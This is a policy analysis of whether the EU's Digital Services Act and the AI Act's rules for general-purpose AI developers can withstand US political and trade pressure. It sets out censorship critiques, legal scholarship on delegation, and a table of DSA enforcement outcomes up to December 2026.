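# Can risk-based safety rules for US frontier AI developers survive US opposition? Evidence from the Digital Services Act

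## The two EU laws, the US objection and what it means for a rule to last

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are European Union laws that rest on a self-assessment duty. Certain large technology companies must identify, judge and reduce the risks in their own products, while a public regulator supervises them and judges their work. The DSA places this duty on online platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, and took full effect in February 2024. One chapter of the AI Act places it on the developers of the most capable AI models. They have had to comply since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, could not fine them for violations until 2 August 2026.

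Most of the companies concerned are American, and the US government has campaigned against the DSA since early 2025. Enforcement of the AI rules began only a few months ago, so the DSA's record is the best available evidence of how they will fare under the same pressure. The evidence is imperfect because the DSA deals largely with what people post, while the AI rules deal largely with how companies build and test models.

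### What the laws require

The DSA has rules for platforms of every size, but its strictest duties fall only on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under the text that the Council of the EU published, their providers must assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Systemic risks are large-scale risks to society. The law lists the spread of illegal content, harm to elections, public health or minors, and harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. National regulators handle most of the smaller services, while the Commission supervises the very large ones. The Commission can demand documents, inspect premises and order urgent measures. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover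 for a breach and up to 1% for misleading answers to its questions.

The AI Act is a much wider law, but only its chapter on general-purpose AI models matters here. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can competently perform many distinct tasks. The chapter applies once a developer places a model on the EU market; IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that research models and prototypes are exempt until then. Every developer, which the law calls a "provider", must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models "with systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, must also test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission alone enforces the chapter, through its AI Office, according to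 the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit, which is half the DSA's, therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

Some companies are now subject to both laws. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so OpenAI has duties under the DSA for the product and under the AI Act for the underlying models. The Commission had already used the DSA against generative AI in January, when it opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

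### Home state and host state

The home state is the country where a regulated company is based, here the United States. The host state is the country or bloc that regulates the company because it serves people there, here mainly the EU. A company can have a legal presence in both. Google, Meta, OpenAI and X all deal with the Commission through Irish subsidiaries. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) explains that a model developer with no EU establishment must appoint a representative there. But the parent company remains subject to American law and exposed to American political pressure.

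The European Commission listed 28 designated services under the DSA on 6 November 2026. Nineteen belong to organisations based in the United States, counting Booking.com as Dutch despite its American parent. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, classes another four shopping and video services as Chinese: AliExpress, TikTok, Temu and Shein. The EU's Code of Practice for AI is a voluntary document of July 2025 that model developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names six companies that signed it. Most of these are also American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and the sixth, Mistral AI, is French. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

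Both laws select companies by size or by the power of their models, and neither mentions nationality. American companies dominate on both measures, which is why the laws fall mainly on them. An American critic can accept that the thresholds are neutrally worded and still object that nearly everything above them is American.

### The US campaign and the EU's answer

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Munich Security Conference that European governments were suppressing speech, and in July the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a staff report that called the DSA a foreign censorship threat. The Commission issued its first DSA fine, against X, in December 2025. President Trump called the fine "censorship", and the State Department soon announced visa bans on five people. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had led early enforcement, as Gulf News'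 *Washington backs X in landmark challenge to EU digital services fine* reports. A letter from 25 US lawmakers on 21 July 2026 urged the president to open trade investigations, according to Foo (2026) in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*. He said three days later that he would, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. In September the Justice Department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's appeal.

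The Commission rejects the censorship charge, the claim that a rule makes companies suppress lawful speech, including Americans' speech. The wording of the DSA gives the Commission's position some support. The law does not itself define what is illegal online, according to the Commission's explanation in Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*. It requires platforms to assess risks to free expression and to consider fundamental rights when they choose how to reduce a risk. The Commission also denies holding back cases to please the White House. Since the threats of July, it has designated three more American services, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. On the AI rules, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has argued that the Act gives innovators legal certainty "while protecting the public interest". The critics' practical worry remains that a platform may remove lawful posts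 to avoid a large fine for failing to reduce a risk.

Censorship is only part of the US complaint. *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a partisan Townhall column of 28 November, is mostly about money. It accuses Europe of fining American companies for outperforming their European competitors and of subsidising local rivals, and gives only half a sentence to pressure to censor political speech. In the Justice Department's announcement on the X case, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate objected on jurisdiction instead. He accused the Commission of trying to reach "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction", although X has its EU headquarters in Ireland. An AI safety rule that never touches speech might avoid the censorship charge, but it would still be a European rule that costs American companies money, so the other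 two objections would probably remain.

The trade threat has moved slowly. The lawmakers wanted to use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets Washington impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds unfair. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, identifies the targets as the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU competition law for the largest platforms. Politico reported on 22 November that the US Trade Representative was preparing Section 301 investigations into digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia, according to SBS's South Korean news report *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*. Six days later, the Townhall column was still urging the president to formally open the EU investigation.

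### Four tests of durability

A rule is politically durable if its text stays intact, its regulator enforces it and companies obey it despite a powerful government's opposition. A law can remain unchanged while nobody applies it, so four separate tests measure durability better than asking only whether the law has survived.

The text has to stay in force. A rule would fail this test if it were repealed or if an amendment removed the substance of a duty. The DSA's next review is due in 2027, and Scott (2026), in *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*, reports that the White House wants to use the review, with European allies, to roll the law back. Pressure to weaken the rules could also come from within Europe, so any change to the text has to be traced to the people who wanted it. The EU has already amended the AI Act to delay its rules on high-risk AI systems until December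 2027 and August 2028. Scott also describes a wider turn in Brussels towards competitiveness and deregulation, whose European roots include a 2024 report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi.

The regulator has to enforce the rule, including against companies from the country that objects to it. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026, but AliExpress is Chinese, so the fine is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat an American company of the same size. This test is also the hardest for outsiders to judge, because they can't see the cases that officials quietly decide not to open. On paper, EU law keeps enforcement independent of politics, but Scott points out that the Commission both writes and enforces the rules, which lets senior politicians push some cases ahead of others. A shortage of staff can also look like reluctance to enforce. A Commission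 official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety.

A separate test of whether a rule lasts is whether companies change their conduct. X is fighting its fine in court with the US government's support, but it has meanwhile renamed its blue checkmarks and won the Commission's approval for a plan to give researchers more data. A company can therefore obey a rule that it publicly opposes. But a rich company might instead pay its fine and carry on as before. A durable rule may still be a poor one, since changed conduct does not prove that it has made anyone safer. Scott finds it hard to point to meaningful improvements in Europeans' experience online since early 2024.

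The host state has to be able to withstand retaliation, which includes tariffs, visa bans and pressure wherever the EU depends on the United States, as it does for support to Ukraine. In February 2026 Scott judged the tariff threat over digital rules "more bark than bite". Washington has since proposed new tariffs, but on a different stated ground. On 25 November USTR (2026), the office of the US Trade Representative, found that 14 economies had unfairly encouraged excess manufacturing capacity. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* gives the proposed rate for EU goods as up to 15%, with an alternative of 20%. Because the stated ground is manufacturing capacity, the proposed tariffs do not count as retaliation for the DSA.

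The 20% is more worrying. Washington may impose it if it finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, and according to the Townhall column, the EU's 2025 trade deal with the United States already contains a digital commitment not to charge American companies fees for using European networks. An administration could therefore use the 20% to tie goods tariffs to digital rules. This is an inference from the terms of the proposal, and the EU's public position is that the tariff ceiling stands. *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that he expected any measures to respect the 15% limit agreed in July 2025.

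The first three tests concern what has happened to a rule, while the fourth concerns what the host state could withstand, so a rule can fail the fourth test before it fails the others. If the EU came to think it could not afford a tariff, enforcement would probably weaken long before anyone amended the law, because dropping a case takes far less political effort than passing an amendment.

### Precision and subject matter

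One possible defence against foreign pressure is to write rules that leave less to argue about. Explaining this idea requires three terms, and each has an everyday example in road traffic.

An open standard leaves whoever applies it to judge what it requires, such as "Drive at a speed that is reasonable for the conditions". The driver guesses what speed is reasonable, and a police officer or a judge may later disagree. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, is precise enough to check with little judgement. A technical rule covers engineering matters, such as the condition of a car's tyres.

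"Technical" describes what a rule is about, while "bright line" and "open standard" describe how precisely it is written. A technical rule on tyres can require at least 1.6 millimetres of tread, which is a bright line, or tyres "in safe condition", which is an open standard. Rules about speech can also be precise or open, as the simplified examples in the table show.

| | Little judgement needed | Much judgement needed |
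|---|---|---|
| About speech | Remove a reported post within 24 hours | Take reasonable measures against harm to public debate |
| About engineering | Notify the regulator when training passes a set amount of computation | Test a model with methods that reflect the state of the art |

The bottom right cell matters most for AI. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, include evaluating them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The subject is technical, but two competent engineers could disagree about whether a company had complied. The law's definition of systemic risk, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is even broader and includes negative effects on "the society as a whole". Even if the DSA's record showed that governments attack precise rules less, it would not follow that a vague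 rule is safer just because its subject is technical.

Rules also vary in how precise they are, and one law usually combines precise rules with open standards. The DSA uses a precise threshold of 45 million users to determine which platforms must meet a set of open standards. The pornography site Stripchat fell below that threshold, and in May 2025 the Commission ended its designation. Applying the threshold still requires deciding who counts as a user. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, barely enough to qualify, and separately 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in. The Commission adds a note to such figures saying that it reserves the right to question the method behind them.

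## How platform self-assessment works and why it invites a censorship charge

Once a service passes 45 million users, its duties on systemic risk depend almost entirely on judgement. The company assesses its own risks, an auditor checks the company's work, and the Commission can disagree with both. Each has to decide what a few broad terms mean, and the process repeats every year.

### The yearly cycle

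The cycle starts with Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a company to assess the systemic risks arising from the design or use of its service. The company must do this at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The article groups the risks under four headings. The first, illegal content, is the most definite because other laws say what is illegal. The second, fundamental rights, is broader, but courts have spent decades interpreting those rights. The third covers "civic discourse", elections and public security. The fourth covers gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors and people's physical and mental wellbeing. The DSA does not define "systemic" or "civic discourse", and "civic discourse" was not an established legal term before the DSA.

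Article 34 also lists parts of the service that the company must examine, including its recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising and terms and conditions. The list does not specify how much harm is too much. The company itself decides which risks are serious and how to measure them.

Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found. The company's measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", with "particular consideration" given to their effect on fundamental rights. The article lists examples, such as redesigning a feature, changing what the algorithm recommends or rewriting the terms and conditions, but does not specify which measure suits which risk. The company chooses, and the Commission may later find the choice inadequate. The Commission can also influence the choice beforehand by publishing guidelines on a particular risk or encouraging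 companies to join a code of conduct. The guidelines and codes are not formally binding, but a company that ignores them may find it harder to show compliance.

Article 37 requires the company to hire and pay an independent auditor to check at least once a year whether it has met these duties. Because the auditor has to work with the same undefined words, it can verify that the company followed its own method but will struggle to say whether the method measured the right harm.

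A company must publish its risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit report within three months of receiving the audit report, so an assessment can be a year old or more before the public reads it. Companies published the first set in November 2024. The Commission does not approve assessments in advance, and a company that hears nothing can't be sure it has complied. If the Commission finds the assessment or the measures inadequate, it can open an investigation and eventually impose a fine.

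Much of the assessment depends on the company's own decisions. For example, a video platform that expected false claims about postal voting to spread before a national election would first have to define the risk. If it chose "false statements about how, when or where to vote", its moderators could check most videos against the official rules. A broader definition, such as "content that undermines trust in the election", would also require them to judge jokes, complaints and honest mistakes.

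The platform then rates the risk, usually by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose users watch political videos 2 billion times in the month before the vote, and 10 million of those views are of videos with false voting claims. The DSA does not say which figure to use, so the platform could truthfully report that the problem affects 0.5% of political viewing and rate the risk as low, or report 10 million views and rate it as high.

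Finally, the platform picks its measures. It could add a link to official voting information, limit the spread of any video that suddenly takes off, rank the false claims lower, or delete them. An auditor might accept any of these if the platform had documented its reasons. The Commission could still decide later that a link was not "effective", so a company that fears a fine may prefer the harsher measures.

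Major platforms already restrict lawful content under this system, and their published reports present these limits as measures against systemic risk (Palumbo, 2025, *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*).

### How the law reaches lawful speech

The censorship charge has a basis in the DSA's text. Recital 84, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law, says platforms should also focus on information "which is not illegal, but contributes to the systemic risks", and it mentions "misleading or deceptive content, including disinformation". Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties by themselves. However, Article 34 also suggests that risk assessments cover legal content, because it lists illegal content as only one of four categories of risk, and the other three would add little if they too covered only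 illegal content.

A platform that acts against illegal content is applying a legislature's decision about what people may not say. But no legislature has decided that a lawful post should be demoted because it harms civic discourse. The platform decides that itself, knowing that the Commission will review the result. It therefore has good reason to find out what the Commission wants, and the American case is largely about the many occasions the Commission has to tell it.

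### The House committee's evidence

*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee, accuses the Commission of a ten-year campaign to control political speech around the world. It draws on documents the committee subpoenaed from technology companies. The evidence is uneven, but some of it is much better than the rhetoric around it.

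TikTok's internal documents are the strongest evidence for the censorship charge. In 2023 the company began editing its worldwide Community Guidelines, the rules on what users may post, to comply with the DSA. A March 2024 summary describes the changes, on the advice of TikTok's lawyers, as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules restricted "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment", "misinformation that undermines public trust" and "media presented out of context". Much speech of this kind is lawful in both Europe and the United States.

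These documents link the DSA directly to a change in what Americans could post, but the passages the committee quotes do not show that a Commission official asked for any of the new rules. TikTok's lawyers may have read the law and decided on their own what would be safest. A self-assessment duty relies on companies to make that judgment, and they can end up restricting more speech than any official requested.

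The Commission also issued its own guidelines on elections in 2024, which it presented as voluntary. They recommend, among other things, making disinformation less prominent. According to Meta's notes of a meeting that March, Prabhat Agarwal, who leads the Commission's DSA enforcement unit, told platforms that if they departed from the recommended practices they would need "alternative measures that are equal or better". Companies could therefore choose a different method, but they had little room to decide that doing less was enough.

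The committee also quotes notes from a May 2025 workshop at which the Commission called "continuous review of [global] community guidelines" a good practice. The committee inserted the word "global". Without it, the quotation does not show that the Commission was asking for changes outside Europe, although a platform with one worldwide set of rules might have made them anyway.

Google's internal e-mails show that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation did not feel voluntary to some of its employees. In June 2023 Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, asked the code's members whether they wanted a new group on generative AI. "We don't really have a choice", a Google employee wrote to colleagues. Another explained that the Commission strongly influenced the agenda of such groups. The e-mails are good evidence of pressure to attend meetings, but weaker evidence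 of pressure to remove particular posts. X left the code that same year, and the Commission eventually fined it over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, rather than for leaving the code. But in September 2024 a senior Commission official, Renate Nikolay, told the code's members that refusing to join "could be taken into account" when the Commission judged a company's compliance.

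The committee's claims about the number of meetings are less convincing. The House Judiciary Committee's press release, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), says that the Commission "repeatedly pressured" platforms in more than 100 closed-door meetings. The report itself counts more than 100 "opportunities" to apply pressure, which is not evidence that the Commission used them. The report also attributes some of Recital 84's language on disinformation to Article 34, which makes the binding part of the law look more explicit about lawful speech than it is.

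Some of the evidence concerns American speech. In 2021 Commission staff asked TikTok how it would handle disinformation about the vaccination of children, which was starting in the United States. In December 2022 they asked several platforms about an American documentary on vaccines, and YouTube replied that it had removed the film. Both requests came before the DSA's risk duties applied to anyone, so the Commission was already in the habit of making informal requests when it gained the power to fine platforms over systemic risk.

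The committee argues that European pressure inevitably changes what Americans see, because platforms can't run separate rules for each country. It says platforms would have to track every user's location, people could get around the rules with a virtual private network, and separate teams of moderators would cost too much. Claes de Vreese, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replies that applying European rules worldwide is the companies' own choice. The committee's own account of German law partly supports him. It mentions posts that platforms had blocked only in Germany, so platforms can treat individual posts differently by country. But a single rulebook is cheaper, and European officials can predict that many companies will choose it.

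De Vreese's comments appear in *Is the EU really censoring Americans, interfering in elections* (Thomas, 2026), a Euronews fact-check that also quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier. Regnier called the report's allegations "pure nonsense". He said that Meta had made 24.5 million moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 and that almost 30% of them were later reversed, which he credited to the DSA. If he is right, the law restores many posts. But appeals normally succeed because a platform misapplied its rules, and the committee's complaint is that the rules themselves changed, so the reversal rate does not rebut the TikTok documents.

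Some of the other replies are more specific. De Vreese told Thomas that the organisers had invited him to two of the meetings in the report, but he did not attend. He said the Commission had used them to show examples of risks, and that a meeting with the Dutch regulator, which the report treats as covert, was published online. His colleague Natali Helberger said the DSA is meant to prevent the censorship of political speech. Thomas himself notes that the law never mentions conservative or populist views. That is a fair answer to the claim that the law's text is partisan, but the law could still be applied in a partisan way, and a term as loose as "civic discourse" would make this hard to detect.

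Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee had already answered the committee's first report, published in July 2025. Their response, *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, compares the DSA's rules on illegal content with American laws on child sexual abuse material and copyright. The comparison works for illegal content, but it leaves out the other three risk categories in Article 34, which give rise to most of the argument about lawful speech.

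### The Breton letter

The incident that American critics cite most readily is a letter, not a formal decision. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, sent it to Elon Musk, the owner of X, on 12 August 2024, hours before X streamed a live conversation between Musk and Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. JURIST's *EU Commissioner urges Elon Musk to comply with EU law* (2024) describes the letter as a reminder of X's duties as a very large online platform, but it was also a warning. In passages that the House Judiciary Committee quotes, Breton wrote of "spillovers" into the EU and said that the Commission would not hesitate to use its full "toolbox". The Commission was already investigating X. According to ARTICLE 19's *Political posturing vs. human rights*, Breton warned that the spread of speech that could "incite violence, hate and racism" might count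 against X in those proceedings. He had in mind both the interview and the far-right riots then taking place in Britain.

The Commission distanced itself from Breton's letter within a day. Euronews (2024) reported that a spokesperson told reporters Breton had not coordinated the timing or wording with the Commission's president or the other commissioners. The spokesperson called the letter general and the interview merely an example of a large event. Fortune (2024) reported a further clarification that the letter was not meant to censor the interview. In November, Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager was still answering written questions about the matter from members of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager defends EU’s neutrality in Musk vs Breton matter*.

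The House committee disputes that Breton acted alone. It cites e-mails from May 2024 in which TikTok asked whether Jourová, who was about to visit California, wanted to discuss preparations for just the EU's elections or also for the American one. The answer was "both". The e-mails show that Breton was not the only commissioner interested in the American election, but not that anyone else threatened a company over it.

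Some of the sharpest criticism came from groups that support the DSA. *Commissioner Breton needs to stop politicising the Digital Services Act* (2024), an open letter from civil society organisations published by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, accepts that X must assess and reduce systemic risks but objects to how Breton used that duty. Breton's letter would have been harder to write under a narrower law. Nobody can tell from the words "civic discourse" whether a live interview with a foreign politician is a systemic risk, so an official can suggest that it might be without identifying any rule it would break.

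### Who is entitled to make these choices

European legal scholars have raised a different objection, about whether companies and the Commission should make such decisions at all. Palumbo, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that the DSA and the AI Act both hand over political choices that the EU treaties reserve for the legislature, mainly the European Parliament and the Council.

He relies partly on the Meroni doctrine, named after *Meroni v High Authority*, a 1958 judgment about powers that a European institution had delegated to private bodies. Under the doctrine, an institution may delegate clearly defined powers that a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to balance competing aims, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the responsible institution.

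His other source is Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the legislature to let the Commission add to or amend only the "non-essential" elements of a law. The EU's Court of Justice treats an element as essential when settling it requires a political choice between conflicting interests. In one case, Council rules let border guards seize ships at sea and apprehend people. The court held that the rules were defective because powers that interfere so seriously with fundamental rights need the legislature's involvement, whether or not any guard ever uses them.

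Palumbo finds the same problem in the duty to manage systemic risk, for three reasons:

- A court has no objective criterion for deciding when civic discourse has suffered harm.
- The choice of which interests to protect, and how strongly, is the central purpose of these laws and can't be treated as a detail.
- A platform that restricts lawful posts interferes with free expression on grounds that no legislature has spelled out.

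The legislature listed the risks and required proportionate measures, but Palumbo argues that these terms are too vague to determine how a platform should treat particular content. A platform could leave a misleading post alone, label it or demote it, and defend any of these choices as proportionate.

The first two reasons also apply to the AI Act, since its definition of systemic risk extends to effects on "society as a whole". The third is weaker there, because a model developer does not moderate what people say to each other. Palumbo suggests, though, that language models may come to control access to information as search engines do. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA makes that comparison less speculative.

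Palumbo acknowledges that the Court of Justice has never applied these principles to risk-based regulation, and that the treaties contain no explicit ban on delegating political choices to private companies. Platforms were also banning lawful posts under their own terms of service long before the DSA, so it is odd to say that the EU delegated this power to them. The argument looks stronger against the Commission, which had no power to supervise those bans before 2022. Palumbo would keep the system but have the legislature make more of the choices.

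Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar whose work Palumbo cites, objects to treating these questions as "risks" because the word suggests a technical problem that experts can quantify and reduce. If a measure makes disinformation less visible but also hides some independent news, people will disagree about whether it was worth it, and no expert can resolve that disagreement. In her view, the language of risk hides the disagreement and gives the decision to those with the most data and the most lawyers, usually the platforms.

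She also objects that each company assesses only its own service. A ban on sexual content may look like sensible child protection on any one platform, but no company has to consider how the same ban on every large platform affects sex workers or adults' freedom of expression. Companies also have reason to choose whatever costs them least. A platform could, for example, take a filter it built to keep advertisers happy and present it as a child safety measure.

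The House committee sees companies giving in to the regulator, while Griffin mainly fears nearly the reverse, that companies will teach the regulator what good practice is. But she shares the committee's concern that when officials influence moderation through guidance and private conversations, nobody can challenge the result as they could challenge a law. She is critical of the platforms' business model, so this part of the American complaint can't be dismissed as lobbying.

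Martin Husovec, of the London School of Economics, thinks the DSA gives the Commission less power than either its critics or some of its supporters believe. Article 34 requires a company to examine a very wide range of risks, but he argues that Article 35 does not require it to act on all of them, or to treat them all alike. On his reading, the Commission can demand measures aimed at illegal content, including removal, but for lawful content it can demand only measures that do not single out particular views, so it could not require a platform to ban or demote a lawful opinion. It could still require tools that give users more control over what they see, or "circuit breakers" that slow anything spreading unusually fast.

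His reasoning is constitutional. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law, and the DSA leaves parliaments to write speech law. If the Commission invented speech rules while supervising platforms, it would take over the legislature's role and take powers from the member states, whose laws define much of what is illegal.

On this reading, some of the Commission's practice looks doubtful. Its election guidelines recommend that platforms make disinformation less prominent, though much of it is lawful. This may be unobjectionable as a suggestion. But if platforms must do something "equal or better", as Meta's notes record, the Commission comes close to demanding what Husovec says it cannot demand.

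Husovec's reading has two limits. First, Palumbo considers it too early to say whether the reading is correct, or whether Article 35 can oblige platforms to restrict lawful content after all. He also doubts that neutral measures can be fully neutral, since most ways of reducing disinformation will affect some opinions more than others. Second, as Husovec recognises, his red line applies to the Commission, so a company remains free to go further than the law requires, and a cautious one may well do so. Even if the courts adopted his reading, TikTok could keep its rule against media "presented out of context".

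### Vague wording or the subject of speech

Clearer drafting would resolve some of these criticisms, but others would disappear only if the law dealt with something other than speech. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Criticism | Would more precise wording help? | Could it arise under a law that never touched speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies restrict lawful posts to be safe | Partly | No, though they might be overcautious in other ways |
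| Officials steer companies through guidelines and meetings | Yes | Yes |
| Companies and the Commission make choices that belong to the legislature | Yes, if the legislature made the choices itself | Yes, if the law protected equally broad interests |
| The language of risk hides political disagreement | Partly | Yes |
| European rules change what Americans can post | No | No, but they could change the products Americans use |

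The first row is marked "partly" because precise rules on speech can also encourage deletion. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly illegal posts, and generally seven days for other illegal ones. The deadlines were precise, but platforms still had to judge whether a post was illegal. The House Judiciary Committee condemns that law too, and quotes Facebook's summary of its effect: "when in doubt, delete". Platforms risked a fine for leaving illegal posts up, so they had good reason to remove doubtful ones even when they had a week to decide.

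Informal pressure has more to do with the law's vagueness. Companies need guidance because they can't tell from the law what would satisfy the regulator, and whoever gives the guidance gains influence over them. That influence would exist under any law with duties this broad, but it is far more controversial when the law concerns speech, above all when an official mentions a presidential candidate. The AI Act also combines open-ended standards with a voluntary code. An American developer could feel it has as little choice about signing the code as Google's staff felt they had about joining a working group, although Meta's refusal to sign shows that a large company can stay out.

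## Which Digital Services Act duties have been enforced under US pressure

By early December 2026 the Commission had fined two Chinese companies, Temu and AliExpress, for assessing their risks badly. It had accused Meta of similar failures three times that year but had not yet fined it. X was still the only American company fined under the DSA, for breaking narrower rules on design and transparency. In its findings so far, the Commission has not accused any platform of handling political speech badly.

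The Commission starts a DSA case by opening formal proceedings, often on several subjects at once. If it thinks the company has broken the law, it issues preliminary findings, a formal accusation that the company can answer after reading the file. The case may then end in a decision that the company broke the law, usually with a fine. A fined company must submit an action plan for fixing the breach. The case may also end in binding commitments, a settlement in which the company promises changes and avoids a fine.

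### Outcomes since 2024

Outcomes up to 24 July 2026 come from the European Commission's list of enforcement actions, and later ones come from Commission notices and press reports. Few announcements give the article number, so the number in several entries is an inference from the duty described.

| Company | Home state | Article | Kind of risk | Preliminary findings | Outcome by early December 2026 |
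|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | US | 25, 39, 40 | Deceptive checkmarks, advertising records, researchers' data | 12 July 2024 | Fined €120 million, 5 December 2025 |
| TikTok | China | 34, 35 | Addictive rewards in the TikTok Lite app | None | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 |
| TikTok | China | 39 | Advertising records | 15 May 2025 | Binding commitments, 5 December 2025 |
| AliExpress | China | Several, including 27, 30 and 39 | Recommendations, advertising, identity of traders | None | Binding commitments, 18 June 2025 |
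| AliExpress | China | 34, 35 | Illegal and unsafe products | 18 June 2025 | Fined €550 million, 20 July 2026 |
| Temu | China | 34 | Illegal and unsafe products | 28 July 2025 | Fined €200 million, 28 May 2026 |
| Meta | US | 16, 20, 25, 40 | Reporting of illegal content, appeals, researchers' data | 24 October 2025 | Binding commitments on reporting and appeals, 30 November 2026 |
| TikTok | China | 40 | Researchers' data | 24 October 2025 | Open |
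| TikTok | China | 34, 35 | Addictive design | 6 February 2026 | Open |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos | Canada, Cyprus, Czechia, Czechia | 28, 34, 35 | Children's access to pornography | 26 March 2026 | Open |
| Meta | US | 34, 35 | Children under 13 on its platforms | 29 April 2026 | Open |
| Meta | US | 34, 35 | Addictive design | 10 July 2026 | Open |
| TikTok | China | 28 | Adults' access to children's accounts | 24 July 2026 | Open |
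| TikTok | China | 34, 35 | "Rabbit holes" and mental health | 6 November 2026 | Open |
| Temu | China | 35 | Illegal and unsafe products | 17 November 2026 | Open |
| Meta | US | 34, 35 | Scam advertisements | 3 December 2026 | Open |

These rows contain 17 sets of preliminary findings if each pornography site is counted separately. A German newspaper report, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, gives a total of 20 without explaining the count. Counting each breach separately when findings covered several, as Meta's did in October 2025, would account for most of the difference, but the table may also be missing a set of findings.

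Five of the 17 findings concern American companies, all of them against Meta or X. By late July 2026 the Commission had gone no further than requests for information with Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, including five requests to YouTube. Formal proceedings against Snapchat had been open since March. Chinese companies account for eight of the findings and €750 million of the €870 million in fines (86%).

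The self-assessment duties in Articles 34 and 35 have become the main basis for enforcement. The findings under them concern unsafe products, children, addictive design, mental health and fraud. None concerns elections or civic discourse, which caused most of the argument over censorship.

### How the Commission proved that a risk assessment was inadequate

The Temu fine was the first for a poor risk assessment. The Commission did not have to hold Temu responsible for any particular dangerous toy, because the breach was in the assessment Temu submitted in 2024. Virkkunen said the assessment underestimated concrete risks and was "not grounded in solid evidence".

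To support that judgement, the Commission hired an independent testing organisation to buy products from the site as an ordinary customer would. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that a very high share of the phone chargers failed basic electrical safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limit or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and product safety authorities had also recorded high failure rates in the same categories. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, had complained about Temu in May 2024 and later ran its own tests, which found toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

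The DSA sets no standard for a good risk assessment, but other EU laws limit how much of a chemical a toy may contain, so a laboratory can find out how many of the products it tests are illegal. The Commission could compare that result with the risk Temu had reported, and a big enough gap would make the assessment inadequate by almost any definition. The Commission could prove a breach of the DSA's vague duty because other laws defined the harm precisely. No comparable rule defines harm to civic discourse, so no equivalent of a test purchase can show that a platform has underestimated it.

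The public evidence behind Temu's fine is incomplete. The testers chose which products to buy, and the published account describes the failure rates only as "high" or "very high". Outsiders therefore can't tell how representative the sample was or how inaccurate Temu's assessment was. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems.

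The open wording also let the Commission cover a practice that the law does not list, which a bright-line rule could not have done without an amendment. Temu pays influencers for the sales they generate, and the Commission held that the company should have considered whether this spread unsafe products. Catalina Goanta, a law professor at Utrecht University, told Jahangir that the Commission had never before treated influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34.

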